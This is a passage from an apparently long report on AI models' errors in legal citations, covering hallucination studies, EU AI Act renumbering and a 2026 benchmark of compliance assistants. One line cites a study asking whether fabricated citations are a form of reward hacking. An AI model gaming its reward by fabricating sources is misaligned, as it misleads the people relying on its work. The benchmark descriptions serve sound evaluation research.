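The benchmark would not reliably detect outdated law either. The models could use only the article supplied, and the experts read the same text, though they could also consult other sources. If that text were superseded, the models' answers could closely match the experts' on a duty that no longer applied. This could happen with Article 10, one of the five in the test, because the amendment moved its paragraph 5 to Article 4a in July 2026, five months after the benchmark paper's date.

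### Why errors in compliance files stay hidden

Compliance documents usually have no opponent who gains by finding a false citation. Colleagues, auditors and regulators may read them closely, but mainly to judge whether the product or process is acceptable. Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department's staff caught the invented books before publication, though both had the chance. According to the Greens, the Finance Department learned of the errors from the media.

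Most compliance files stay private. Rudge could spot the false book only because the department had put the report on its website. If Deloitte had written the same footnotes in a confidential file for a company, the few people able to recognise the mistake would probably never have seen it.

Authorities can also review a document years after it was written. Under Article 18 of the AI Act, providers must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The main high-risk duties do not apply yet, so there is no enforcement record. An inspector who opens a file in 2032 will have to work out which version of the law applied when the company wrote it. Comparing the file with the 2032 version could make a correct citation look wrong.

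Sources can change within weeks. By the time department staff checked the web pages cited in Deloitte's footnotes, the government had updated several of them. One was the Social Security Guide, the official policy manual. Deloitte had cited it by version number and date, so staff could accept the citation even though the page had changed.

Charlotin's database covers only court decisions, and no well-known public database does the same for compliance documents. General collections of AI failures, such as the AI Incident Database, rely largely on press reports, so they miss errors that nobody has made public. A company that finds a wrong citation in its own file can usually correct it without telling anyone outside.

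According to a press report reposted by amediadragon (2025), the Finance Department looked for more cases like this one by writing to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year. It also asked the firm what it had done to make sure that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere".

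## Invented provisions in research tools and current models

The first large tests of how often AI tools get the law wrong used models from 2023 and early 2024. Error rates ranged from a sixth to nearly nine-tenths of answers, mostly about court cases. In a Thai test from November 2026, the best models almost never cited a section that does not exist. The same study included an experiment on a different error, reading the wrong version of a real section.

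### Chatbots and research tools in 2023 and 2024

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four general-purpose models about real US federal court cases. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court and sent more than 800,000 queries, from easy ones (which court decided this case?) to hard ones (what did the court hold?). Where they had a reference answer, they counted any answer that differed from it as a hallucination, but they didn't count refusals as hallucinations. The hallucination rate ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

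The models did best when asked whether a case exists, partly because they tended to answer yes about any case, and every case in the main test was real. Asking them whether a citation was genuine was therefore a poor way to check it.

None of the questions was about legislation, and the rates for court cases do not apply to it. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that three older models cited in exam answers and found that 66.9% of the precedents and 14.8% of the laws were false. A country has far fewer statute sections than judgments, and other texts repeat the sections more often, which probably explains much of the gap.

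In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial research tools between March and May 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three use retrieval, which the vendors had promoted as a remedy for hallucination. The researchers wrote or adapted most of the 202 questions and graded the answers by hand.

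| Question type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Questions from practice bar exams |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in one group of states accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

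They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. This definition is much broader than invention. It would include an answer that correctly described the constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Vendors sometimes used the word more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

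By the wider definition, Westlaw's tool hallucinated in a third of its answers and the other two in just over a sixth. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, which left it fewer chances to be wrong. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, so they had more chances to include a false statement.

Some of the errors were about legislation. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph that does not exist in Rule 4007 of the federal bankruptcy rules. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as if it were in force, and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

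Magesh and colleagues sorted the errors by cause, not by whether a cited provision existed, so the rate of 17% to 33% does not measure how often the tools invented provisions. One cause, "inapplicable authority", covers overruled law and law from the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court. It contributed to between 23% and 38% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the tool.

They also deliberately chose hard questions and warned that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. In June 2026, UNC Law Library still gave 17% to 33% as the hallucination rates of legal research systems, although those figures describe products from two years earlier.

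### How the Thai test identifies an invented section

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) presents a test built from the decisions of Thailand's Supreme Court, Constitutional Court and Supreme Administrative Court. The test has 1,670 items in 17 areas of law, from family law to government contracts. Each item contains the facts of a case and the date of the decision, and the model being tested must give the outcome, the reasoning and the sections of law that apply. The reference answers are in the courts' own words. Language models extracted the items, and human reviewers compared each one with the original ruling.

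The researchers check citations against a collection of 394,943 dated texts, which covers every version of 106,041 sections in 5,912 laws. They count a cited section as invented in two situations: the collection has no such law, or it has the law but the law has no such section. They leave out references without a section number and citations that the collection cannot settle, such as those to ministerial regulations. The rate is then:

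*invention rate = invented sections ÷ (cited sections − sections the collection cannot settle)*

Checking citations against a register of statutes works only if the register is nearly complete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) describes a checker that used a sparse register and flagged 54 different citations as suspect, all of them real. With a fuller register, the checker flagged only four, two of which were confirmed inventions.

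*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) may understate the rate of fabricated legal citations because it did not count unverifiable citations as fabricated. These made up 9.37% of the legal citations, compared with 0.15% or less of the medical and academic ones.

The Thai rule has three gaps that matter for compliance documents:

- **Regulations.** If a model makes up a ministerial regulation, the error never enters the count. Compliance documents often cite detailed rules of this kind.
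- **Paragraphs.** The check works on whole sections. It would pass an invented paragraph in a real section, like the one Westlaw's tool described in 2024.
- **Old law.** A section that Parliament repealed decades ago is still real, so it passes as long as the collection holds its text.

### Invention rates from memory and with search

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models on 500 items, which they keep secret so that developers cannot train on them. Thirteen of the models are proprietary and 20 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Each model answered once from memory and once with a tool that searches the law in force on the date of the decision.

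Citing from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 cited sections, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Three versions of Google's Gemini 4 invented between one and four each. These five models, which also had the best overall scores, together invented 9 of 23,273 cited sections, or about 1 in 2,600. Even zero in 6,157 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 2,000, or somewhat higher if errors cluster in the same answers.

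Some open-weight models had far higher rates, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which invented 53% of the sections it cited. The table compares rates for selected models working from memory and with the search tool.

| Model | Invented, from memory | Invented, with search | Searches per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.0% | 8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.02% | 0.0% | 9.8 |
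| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 5.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 1.1% | 10.3 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% | 23.8% | 0 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 24.4% | 0.1% | 4.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 37.6% | 0.7% | 5.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.3% | 0.5% | 2.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% | 6.7% | 2.9 |

The researchers found 19,815 invented citations among those the 33 models produced from memory. Of these, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and most of those came from the two Nemotron 3 Nano models. The other 3,606 named a real law but a section that is not in it. Someone who checked only whether each law exists would therefore have caught about four-fifths of the invented citations, and would have had to look for the section in the law itself to catch the rest.

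A search tool almost eliminates invented citations, but only if the model uses it. OpenThaiGPT never called the tool, so its rate of invented citations did not change. Three other models also never called it, and they invented between 11.3% and 19.4% of their citations even though it was available. One of these three, OpenThai 2.0 Legal, was trained on Thai legal text. The general model it was built from does search, so the legal training seems to have stopped it from searching. A company choosing a "legal" model should check whether the model searches before it answers.

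Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that whether a model searches determines how often it invents citations. That is mostly right, but a model also has to use what it finds. Nemotron 3 Nano and its Omni version search equally often, yet the share of citations that Omni invents is over ten times as high.

With the search tool, 27 models scored higher overall and six scored lower, including the four that never called it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, rising from 3.79 to 6.39 out of 10. With search, its invention rate rounds to zero and it costs about two cents per item, compared with $1.16 for Claude Fable 5.1. Avoiding invented sections no longer requires the most expensive model, although Fable 5.1 still gave better answers, scoring 7.78.

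A section can exist and still be the wrong one to cite. With search, Fable 5.1 found 88% of the sections the courts relied on, but only 39% of the sections it cited were among them. Many of the extra citations are probably harmless, since models often add related sections of the same law. In a compliance document, though, someone has to check whether each one imposes another duty.

### The right section in the wrong version

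In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court decided a dispute over a dead woman's old-age payment from the Social Security Fund. She had no husband or children, her parents had died before her and she had not named a beneficiary. Her sister claimed the money. A lower court had ruled that it was part of the woman's estate and passed to her heirs under the general law of inheritance.

The Supreme Court disagreed because section 77 *quater* of the Social Security Act listed the people who could receive the payment, and a sister was not on the list. A later amendment added siblings, who now come first if nobody on the original list is alive. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave a model the text in force in 2014, it answered that the sister could not claim, as the court had held. When they gave it the current text, it answered that she was first in line.

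The section number is the same in both versions, and the current text would be correct for a death today. The researchers give inconsistent dates for the two versions (1999 and 2015 in one place, 2002 and 2023 in another), but the old text governed the 2014 decision on either set of dates.

They then measured this effect on all 1,670 items with 13 open-weight models. Each model received the sections the court had relied on, once as they stood on the date of the decision and once as they stood on 1 September 2026. If Parliament had repealed a section by then, the model received no current text for it.

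Three language models scored other models' answers from 0 to 10 using the rubric of the Thai Bar Council, which sets the bar exam, and the researchers took the median score. An answer with the wrong outcome can get at most 4 points, and the rest depends on the reasoning.

| Law that the court relied on | Items | Points lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since the decision | 487 | 0.01 |
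| Amended since the decision | 759 | 0.25 |
| – amendment changed the relevant rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| – amendment changed only the wording | 331 | 0.00 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The losses are small on average because most answers reached the same outcome with either text. The share of answers that agreed with the court fell from 59.2% to 57.6% on amended law and from 58.4% to 53.9% on repealed law. Most of the lost points came from weaker reasoning in answers that still had the right outcome. A small average loss can still include a few completely wrong answers, such as the one about the sister.

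The size of an amendment was a poor guide to whether it mattered. The researchers compared the old text *a* with the new text *b* by splitting each into overlapping sequences of three characters, *T*(*a*) and *T*(*b*), and measuring how many they share:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |*T*(*a*) ∩ *T*(*b*)| ÷ |*T*(*a*) ∪ *T*(*b*)|

The distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no sequence in common. Changes of wording lowered the score by almost nothing at any distance, but changes to the rule lowered it by 0.21 points even when the edit was smaller than the median, and by 0.54 points when it was larger.

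Section 116 of the Bankruptcy Act used to protect good-faith buyers from "the two preceding sections". In 1999, an amendment replaced these words with "Section 115", which removed the protection for buyers whose purchases a court had revoked under section 114. A reviewer who skips small differences between two versions would miss a change like this, or a missing *nicht* ("not") in the German AI Act.

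The researchers also scored citations separately with a measure called F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of cited sections that the court relied on) and recall *R* (the share of the court's sections that the model cited):

*F1* = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Where an amendment had changed the rule, the current text lowered F1 by 0.04, which is 4% of its 0-to-1 scale. The loss of 0.45 points in the overall score is 4.5% of its 0-to-10 scale, so the two losses differ less than the contrast drawn by Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggests. On repealed law, F1 across the whole test fell by more, between 0.05 and 0.14 depending on the model, because the models had no current section to cite.

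A better reason to distrust F1 here is that it matches section numbers and ignores versions, so a model that cites section 77 *quater* gets full credit whichever version of the text it used.

The experiment did not include any of the best current models. The researchers expect the wrong version of a law to lower scores more as models improve, because the stronger of the 13 models tested relied more on the supplied text and lost more points. The strongest, Muse Glimmer 30B, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. But this trend may not continue. Fable 5.1 scores 7.40 from memory alone, so it may recall the older wording well enough to detect that the supplied text is too recent for the case.

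In a second version of the experiment, the models had to find the sections themselves. Switching the search from current law to the law in force on the decision date recovered 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. The search software applied the date filter, so the models did not have to choose a version of the law. Even so, the search found the court's sections only 48% of the time, up from 40% with current law.

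### Existing benchmarks do not grade the version

Changes in the law affect a large share of legal questions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% of all decisions, and 67.1% of those by the Supreme Court, cite at least one provision that Parliament has since amended or repealed. Of the 1,031 Acts passed since 2002, 55% amend or repeal an earlier one.

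They also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions to see what each one records about time:

| What the benchmark records | Benchmarks (of 53) |
|---|---|
| Statutes in the reference answers, at least in part | 44 |
| The date of every item | 10 |
| The version of the statute behind the answer | 9 |
| The date of the statute text it used | 10 |
| A grade for whether the model used the right version | 0 |

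The researchers had an interest in this result because their own benchmark fills the gap, but they published the evidence behind every entry. The count of zero also depends on a strict reading. The nine benchmarks that record a version include a French tax test built to study outdated law. NitiBench+ does not grade the version directly either. Its F1 score ignores versions, and a wrong version loses points only if it damages the outcome or the reasoning.

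A benchmark can also go out of date. The same team's earlier test, NitiBench, used Thai law as it stood in 2024. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in its main set no longer match the current text. One is to section 1435 of the Civil and Commercial Code, where the minimum age for marriage changed in 2025. NitiBench would now mark the new age as incorrect.

### How far the Thai results apply elsewhere

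The best comparison is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which 15 models gave 5,140 citations to numbered laws and provisions. An LLM judge classed 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as real but wrong for the claim, and 1.6% as nonexistent. As in Thailand, the weakest models invented citations most often, up to 5.8% of the time for Amazon's Nova Lite. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, but almost one in ten of its citations was wrong or nonexistent.

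A team of three legal experts agreed with the Colombian judge's decisions on citations in 91% of cases. That check counted wrong and invented citations together, so the split between them is less certain than the total. The Colombian result supports the general pattern that good models rarely invent provisions and more often choose the wrong one. However, the worst Thai result was about nine times the worst Colombian one, so the Thai percentages can't be assumed to hold in other countries.

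Other studies draw the line around "fabrication" differently, which makes their rates hard to compare:

- *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tests models on the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's data protection law. It counts a real but wrong article as a fabrication and uses "invention" for article numbers that the law does not have. The fabrication rate of 24% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B is therefore not a rate of invented provisions.
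- *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of errors in Chinese law, separates invention from misuse. "Article 1300 of the Civil Code" is an invention, because the Code has only 1,260 articles. Citing Article 1062 for joint marital debts is a misuse, because that article is about joint property.

Invention rates are probably low for EU law too. Like Thai law, it consists largely of numbered provisions in an official text. Much more has been written online in English than in Thai, so a model that reproduces Thai sections accurately can probably reproduce the main EU regulations at least as accurately.

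The Thai result calls for caution mainly because the questions come from published court decisions. Although the test items are secret, a model may have seen the decisions in training, along with the correct section numbers. A model has less training text to draw on for a new regulation with no case law, so the Thai result is stronger evidence about well-known codes than about a technical rule that came into force last month.

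The version experiment is harder to apply to compliance documents because it tests the opposite mistake. The Thai models received text that was too new for an old case, while a company describing its current duties is more likely to get text that is too old. Either mistake can produce a wrong answer if the rule has changed, but they have different effects when a section has been repealed. In the Thai experiment, the repealed section was missing, and the model had to answer without it. A model drafting a compliance document from old text would find the section and report a duty that no longer exists. The 0.79-point loss does not measure that error, but tests on German and Chinese law come closer.

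## Renumbered articles in the EU AI Act

Sections in the Thai experiment kept their numbers while Parliament changed their text, but much of the AI Act's text also moved to new numbers before it became law. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot was in Article 52 from the 2021 proposal until early 2024. It is now in Article 50, and Article 52 covers the procedure for classifying general-purpose models (models that companies can build many different products on) as a "systemic risk". A compliance document that cites Article 52 for its chatbot notice therefore gives the wrong article for a real duty.

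### How the numbers moved before adoption

The table follows ten subjects through the Commission's proposal of April 2021, Parliament's position of June 2023, the compromise text of January 2024 and the law published in July 2024.

| Subject | 2021 proposal | Parliament 2023 | January 2024 | Law | What the old number covers now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of deployers | 29 | 29 | 29 | 26 | Applications from bodies that want to certify AI systems |
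| Fundamental rights impact assessment | – | 29a | 29a | 27 | Nothing |
| Transparency (chatbots, deepfakes) | 52 | 52 | 52 | 50 | Procedure for classifying general-purpose models |
| General-purpose models | – | 28b | 52a–52e | 51–56 | Nothing |
| National authorities | 59 | 59 | 59 | 70 | Reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes |
| Monitoring after sale | 61 | 61 | 61 | 72 | Consent of people who take part in real-world tests |
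| Reports of serious incidents | 62 | 62 | 62 | 73 | Support for small companies |
| Penalties | 71 | 71 | 71 | 99 | The EU database of high-risk systems |
| Systems already on the market | 83 | 83 | 83 | 111 | Formal non-compliance, such as a missing CE mark |
| Dates of application | 85 | 85 | 85 | 113 | The right to complain to an authority |

The draft numbers hardly change from 2021 to January 2024 because EU negotiators usually keep a proposal's numbering while they work on it, adding letters to the numbers of new articles and leaving gaps where they delete old ones. The Council of the European Union (2023) circulated a list of articles ready for political confirmation, which included Articles 60 to 68e but left out 54a, 54b and 63a. The January 2024 text still followed this system. Its cover note, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament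 and of the Council* (2024), discusses the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 29a and penalties under Article 71. The institutions' lawyers numbered the articles consecutively later, when they prepared the text for adoption.

The article numbers changed by different amounts, so no single correction converts an old number into a new one. The number for deployers' duties fell by three and the number for transparency fell by two, because the legislators dropped or merged more of the early articles than they added. The number for monitoring after sale rose by 11 and the number for penalties rose by 28, because the new articles on general-purpose models, testing, governance and enforcement come before them.

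The proposal had 85 articles and the law has 113, numbered without gaps. Every article number in the proposal therefore also exists in the law, so checking that a cited number exists would not catch citations that use the proposal's numbering.

Lettered article numbers are mostly absent from the AI Act, so a reviewer can mistake a renumbered provision for an invented one. For example, the law has never had an Article 52a, but a model that cites "Article 52a of the AI Act" has more likely reproduced the January 2024 draft. In that draft, Article 52a set out when a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, a rule that is now in Article 51. A reviewer who deletes the citation as an invention may remove a duty that the company has.

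A letter does not prove that a number comes from a draft, either. Article 4a has meant three different things:

- In the Council's 2022 text, it dealt with general-purpose AI systems.
- In Parliament's 2023 position, it set out general principles for all AI systems.
- In the law since July 2026, it has allowed the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias.

Article 4b is just as ambiguous. In a note on the last open topics in the negotiations, the Council of the European Union contrasted its own Article 4b, on general-purpose systems, with Parliament's Article 28b, on foundation models. Parliament's text also had an Article 4b, but it covered AI literacy, which is now in Article 4. Neither version revised anything in the Commission's proposal. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, general-purpose models were not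 part of the first draft.

### Moves inside articles and annexes

Some articles kept their numbers throughout while their points and wording changed, including Article 5 on prohibited practices and Articles 9 to 15 on the core requirements for high-risk systems. In the January 2024 text, Article 5(1)(d) covered police use of real-time facial recognition and similar identification in public places. In the final law, Article 5(1)(h) covers this, and point (d) prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Checking only the article number would not catch a citation to the old point.

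Article 3(1), which defines an AI system, kept its number, but the negotiators rewrote it to follow the definition used by international organisations such as the OECD. A document could quote the 2021 definition under the correct number, so a reviewer would have to compare the wording to find the error.

The final law also renumbered the annexes. The list of EU product laws that bring machinery, toys or medical devices into the high-risk category was Annex II in the drafts and is Annex I in the law. Annex II now lists the crimes for which police may use real-time biometric identification. The January 2024 cover note gives a 36-month deadline for "high-risk AI systems covered by Annex II", which seems to be about policing when read with the final numbering.

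An amount can sometimes show which version of the Act a passage comes from when the article number cannot. All three drafts put the maximum fine for a prohibited practice in Article 71, but the amounts differed. The Commission proposed €30 million or 6% of annual turnover in 2021, and Parliament wanted €40 million or 7%. The January 2024 compromise was €35 million or 7%, which became Article 99(3). If a document gives the maximum fine as 6% of turnover, that figure comes from the 2021 proposal, even if someone has updated the article number.

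### Draft numbers on published websites

People who look up the Act online still find article numbers from drafts, sometimes without a warning. An undated page by the law firm White & Case cites "Art. 52a EU AI Act" for the classification of systemic-risk models, Article 3(1)(44b) for the definition of a general-purpose model and Article 2(5a) for the research exemption. In the adopted Act, these provisions are Articles 51, 3(63) and 2(6). The page describes them well enough, but it presents the draft numbers as those of the Act.

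Someone who notices that Article 52a does not exist may assume the "a" is a typo and change the citation to Article 52. The new citation would also be wrong, but it would look right because Article 52 exists and is about the same models.

Holistic AI's *Fines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* (2024) reproduces a better-labelled draft provision, Article 72a, which allowed fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A line under the heading gives the date, 6 February 2024, and identifies the text as the version national representatives had endorsed four days earlier. The fines are now in Article 101.

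Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, has since rebuilt the site. In *The EU AI Act, made easier to navigate*, the company promises legal text checked against EUR-Lex, a link from each provision to the official source, and notices on pages that describe an outdated legal position. These safeguards are sensible, but the company's *Explore the EU AI Act* lists 119 articles and 14 annexes in its introduction and 113 articles and 13 annexes in a summary further down.

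The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act inserted six articles (4a, 60a and 75a to 75d) and one annex, so different counts can each have been correct at some point. The last article is still number 113. Comparing a citation with that number therefore still works for plain article numbers, but checking lettered ones requires an updated list.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Amendments to a published EU law usually keep the existing numbering. The 2026 act deleted Article 10(5) but did not renumber paragraph 6. It also deleted the first of the twelve product laws in Section A of Annex I, and the remaining eleven are still points 2 to 12. Companies can therefore keep most of their old references, but they have to check what each provision now contains.

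The new start dates for high-risk systems, December 2027 and August 2028, are the best-known change. The amending act, as the Official Journal of the European Union published it, also changed several smaller duties and deadlines that a compliance document might cite:

| Subject | 2024 text | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 (Article 50(2)) | Due 2 August 2026 | Due 2 December 2026 |
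| High-risk systems exempt because they were already on the market (Article 111(2)) | On the market before 2 August 2026 | On the market before the high-risk rules start to apply |
| National regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision (Article 57) | Due 2 August 2026 | Due 2 August 2027 |
| Machinery (Annex I) | Section A: the high-risk rules apply directly | Section B: most requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation |
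| Simplified quality management (Article 63) | Microenterprises | All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises |
| Registration of Annex III systems that the provider considers not high-risk (Annex VIII, Section B) | Nine items of information | Seven |
| Help for a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one (Article 25(2)) | Not in the list of duties that carry fines under Article 99(4) | In the list |

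The exemption for existing systems now covers many more products. Suppose a company first sells a recruitment tool in October 2026. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties would have applied from the first sale. Under the amended text, they apply only if the company significantly changes the design on or after 2 December 2027. According to the preamble, one unit on the market before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same.

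Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The January 2024 cover note described this deadline as four years from the date of application, and the 2024 law replaced that formula with a fixed date. The amendment postponed the start of the high-risk rules but left the fixed date unchanged. Someone who added the draft's four years to the new start date would get 2 December 2031, which is sixteen months too late, even though both inputs come from official texts.

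The rule on sensitive data is the clearest example of one that both moved and changed. Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use data such as ethnicity or health records to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Article 4a(1) keeps those conditions. Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. A document that only replaces "10(5)" with "4a" would therefore cite the right article but might leave out a permission the company could use.

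The move also changed when the rule applies. Article 10 belongs to the high-risk chapter, and companies will not have to follow most of that chapter until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 4a is in the first chapter, which already applies. The legislators did this so that providers could lawfully look for bias while preparing for the high-risk rules.

The two new prohibitions in Article 5(1), on intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material, are broadly worded, but a new Article 5(1a) narrows them. A provider breaks them only if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such material. A compliance document that quoted only the new points of Article 5(1) would overstate the prohibitions for almost every image generator.

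A change in an annex can remove a whole set of duties, as happened with machinery. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, mainly the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and the provisions that amend other laws. The Commission must add matching safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. If a robot manufacturer filed a plan in June 2026 to follow the conformity procedure in Article 43(3), that plan now cites real, correctly numbered articles that no longer apply to its product.

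### The 2026 Q&A Challenge

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tests how well AI assistants answer questions about the Act and cite it. All three authors are affiliated with regenold, the German regulatory services company that organised and funded the test. One expert wrote 110 open-ended questions and a second reviewed them. Each question has a list of points that a correct answer must include, and most also have a list of articles or annexes that it should cite.

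The organisers contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five entered an assistant built for this kind of work. None saw the test questions beforehand. The organisers compared these assistants with three general-purpose baselines:

- GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in the second quarter of 2026, with web search
- the same model with five retrieved excerpts from the official English text
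- an unnamed product with built-in search, released in early 2025

They scored references by a fixed rule, without an LLM judge:

*reference score = 100 × the average, over all questions, of (expected references found ÷ expected references)*

The loose score is based only on the article or annex. The strict score also includes the next level down, so "Article 50" does not match an expected "Article 50(1)". Twelve questions have no expected reference, which leaves 98, each worth about one point.

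| System | Type | Loose | Strict | Strict, after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | Specialist | 98.8 | 95.7 | 93.5 |
| Pharos Labs | Specialist | 95.4 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | Baseline | 98.5 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | Baseline | 99.1 | 89.7 | 82.3 |
| Antifragile AI | Specialist | 92.4 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| Anonymous 1 | Specialist | 81.0 | 67.7 | 61.6 |
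| Anonymous 2 | Specialist | 87.5 | 66.0 | 51.3 |
| Search product from early 2025 | Baseline | 83.0 | 53.6 | 58.4 |

GPT-5.5 with web search found more of the expected articles than any specialist tool. The two best specialist tools beat it only at paragraph level, by three to six points, or roughly three to six questions. The other three did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both measures. A company therefore cannot assume that a specialist tool for the AI Act cites it better than a general model with search.

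For the last column, each assistant received a made-up conversation about the Act, followed by the question. After the first answer, a simulated user said that it might contain hallucinations and asked again. GPT-5.5's strict score fell by 7.4 points with web search and by 0.2 with retrieval from the official text. A fixed official source may make a model less likely to abandon a correct paragraph number. However, each system answered each question only once under these conditions, so the difference could be partly chance.

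The scores measure how many expected references an assistant found, not how many of its references were right. Virgolin and colleagues reported extra references separately, on a scale where one extra reference per expected reference gives 50. GPT-5.5 with web search scored 52.3 on that scale. Like the best model in the Thai test, it found most of the expected provisions but added many others.

Correct answers were only weakly correlated with correct references (0.18 across all responses). The eight systems missed between 22% and 24% of expected paragraphs whether the author had rated the question easy, medium or hard.

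### Omitted paragraphs and neighbouring articles

Many of the strict failures are citations that omit the paragraph or point rather than give a wrong one. When asked how Annex II relates to prohibited uses of AI, Ansvar AI cited Article 5 and Annex II, but the expected references were Article 5(1) and Annex II. Pharos Labs cited only "Annex VII" when asked what point 5.1 of that annex contains. Eleven of the 16 answers to the Annex VII question (eight systems, each with and without the challenge) missed the expected reference.

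An omission like this does less harm than a wrong number. But Article 5(1) now contains ten separate prohibitions, so when a document cites only "Article 5" for one of them, the reader has to work out which one its author considered.

In other answers, the assistant cited an article on a related subject. When asked what "testing data" means, GPT-5.5 with retrieval cited several paragraphs of Articles 9 and 10, which require testing and set rules for the data, instead of the definition in Article 3(32). An answer could also cite only one of two expected articles. For the meaning of "AI regulatory sandbox", Pharos Labs cited the definition in Article 3(55) but left out Article 57(5), which describes what a sandbox does.

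Some of the recorded errors are debatable. All 16 answers to a question about systems that interact directly with people were marked wrong. The test required both Article 50(1) and Article 50(4). Article 50(1) covers such systems, but Article 50(4) covers deepfakes and AI-written news, so a careful lawyer might leave it out.

The expected reference may also be wrong for a question about whether a manufacturer had to register an industrial robot in the EU database. The expected reference was Article 71(1), which requires the Commission to set up the database. Pharos Labs cited Article 49(1), which covers what providers must register and is arguably the better answer. If a few of the expected references are wrong, the best systems' true scores are somewhat higher than those in the table.

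### What the Challenge leaves unmeasured

The organisers graded answers against the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, before the amendment. They tested contestants as they enrolled, until about mid-August, but the amendment entered into force on 27 July. An assistant that searched the web in August could therefore lose points for applying the current law.

At least three of the questions depend on text that the amendment changed:

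- **Sensitive data.** The question asks what Article 10(5) allows. That paragraph no longer exists, and a current answer would cite Article 4a.
- **The robot.** The expected references include Article 43(3), which no longer applies directly to machinery.
- **Existing systems.** The question asks about high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026, which is no longer the cut-off date.

A company that used the published questions today to choose an assistant would give credit for outdated answers to all three. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for the amended Act and that the benchmark will need regular updates.

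The organisers sell regulatory services, which gives them a commercial interest in a report on which AI tools are ready for regulatory work. Contestants could ask for anonymity after seeing their results, and the two that did had the lowest overall scores. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, so the five specialist tools may not be typical of those on sale. In the results' favour, the organisers published their code and scoring rules, and they reported that two general baselines beat three of the five specialists, which is unflattering to the industry.

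Virgolin and colleagues did not count draft numbers as a separate type of error. If an assistant cited Article 52 for a chatbot notice, the scoring would record a missing Article 50 and an unexpected Article 52, as it would for any other wrong article. Because the two numbers are close, someone reviewing the failures could easily mistake the draft number for a neighbouring article. The same is true when an assistant cites Article 29 instead of Article 26 for deployers.

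The Challenge therefore doesn't measure how often assistants cite draft numbers, and neither does AIReg-Bench, which supplied the correct article to every model. The best systems' high loose scores do limit how often they could have cited a draft number in place of the correct one. GPT-5.5 with web search missed fewer than 1% of the expected articles, so it can hardly have made this substitution often, though it may have cited draft numbers alongside the correct ones. The search product from early 2025 missed 17%, and draft numbers could account for many of those errors or none.

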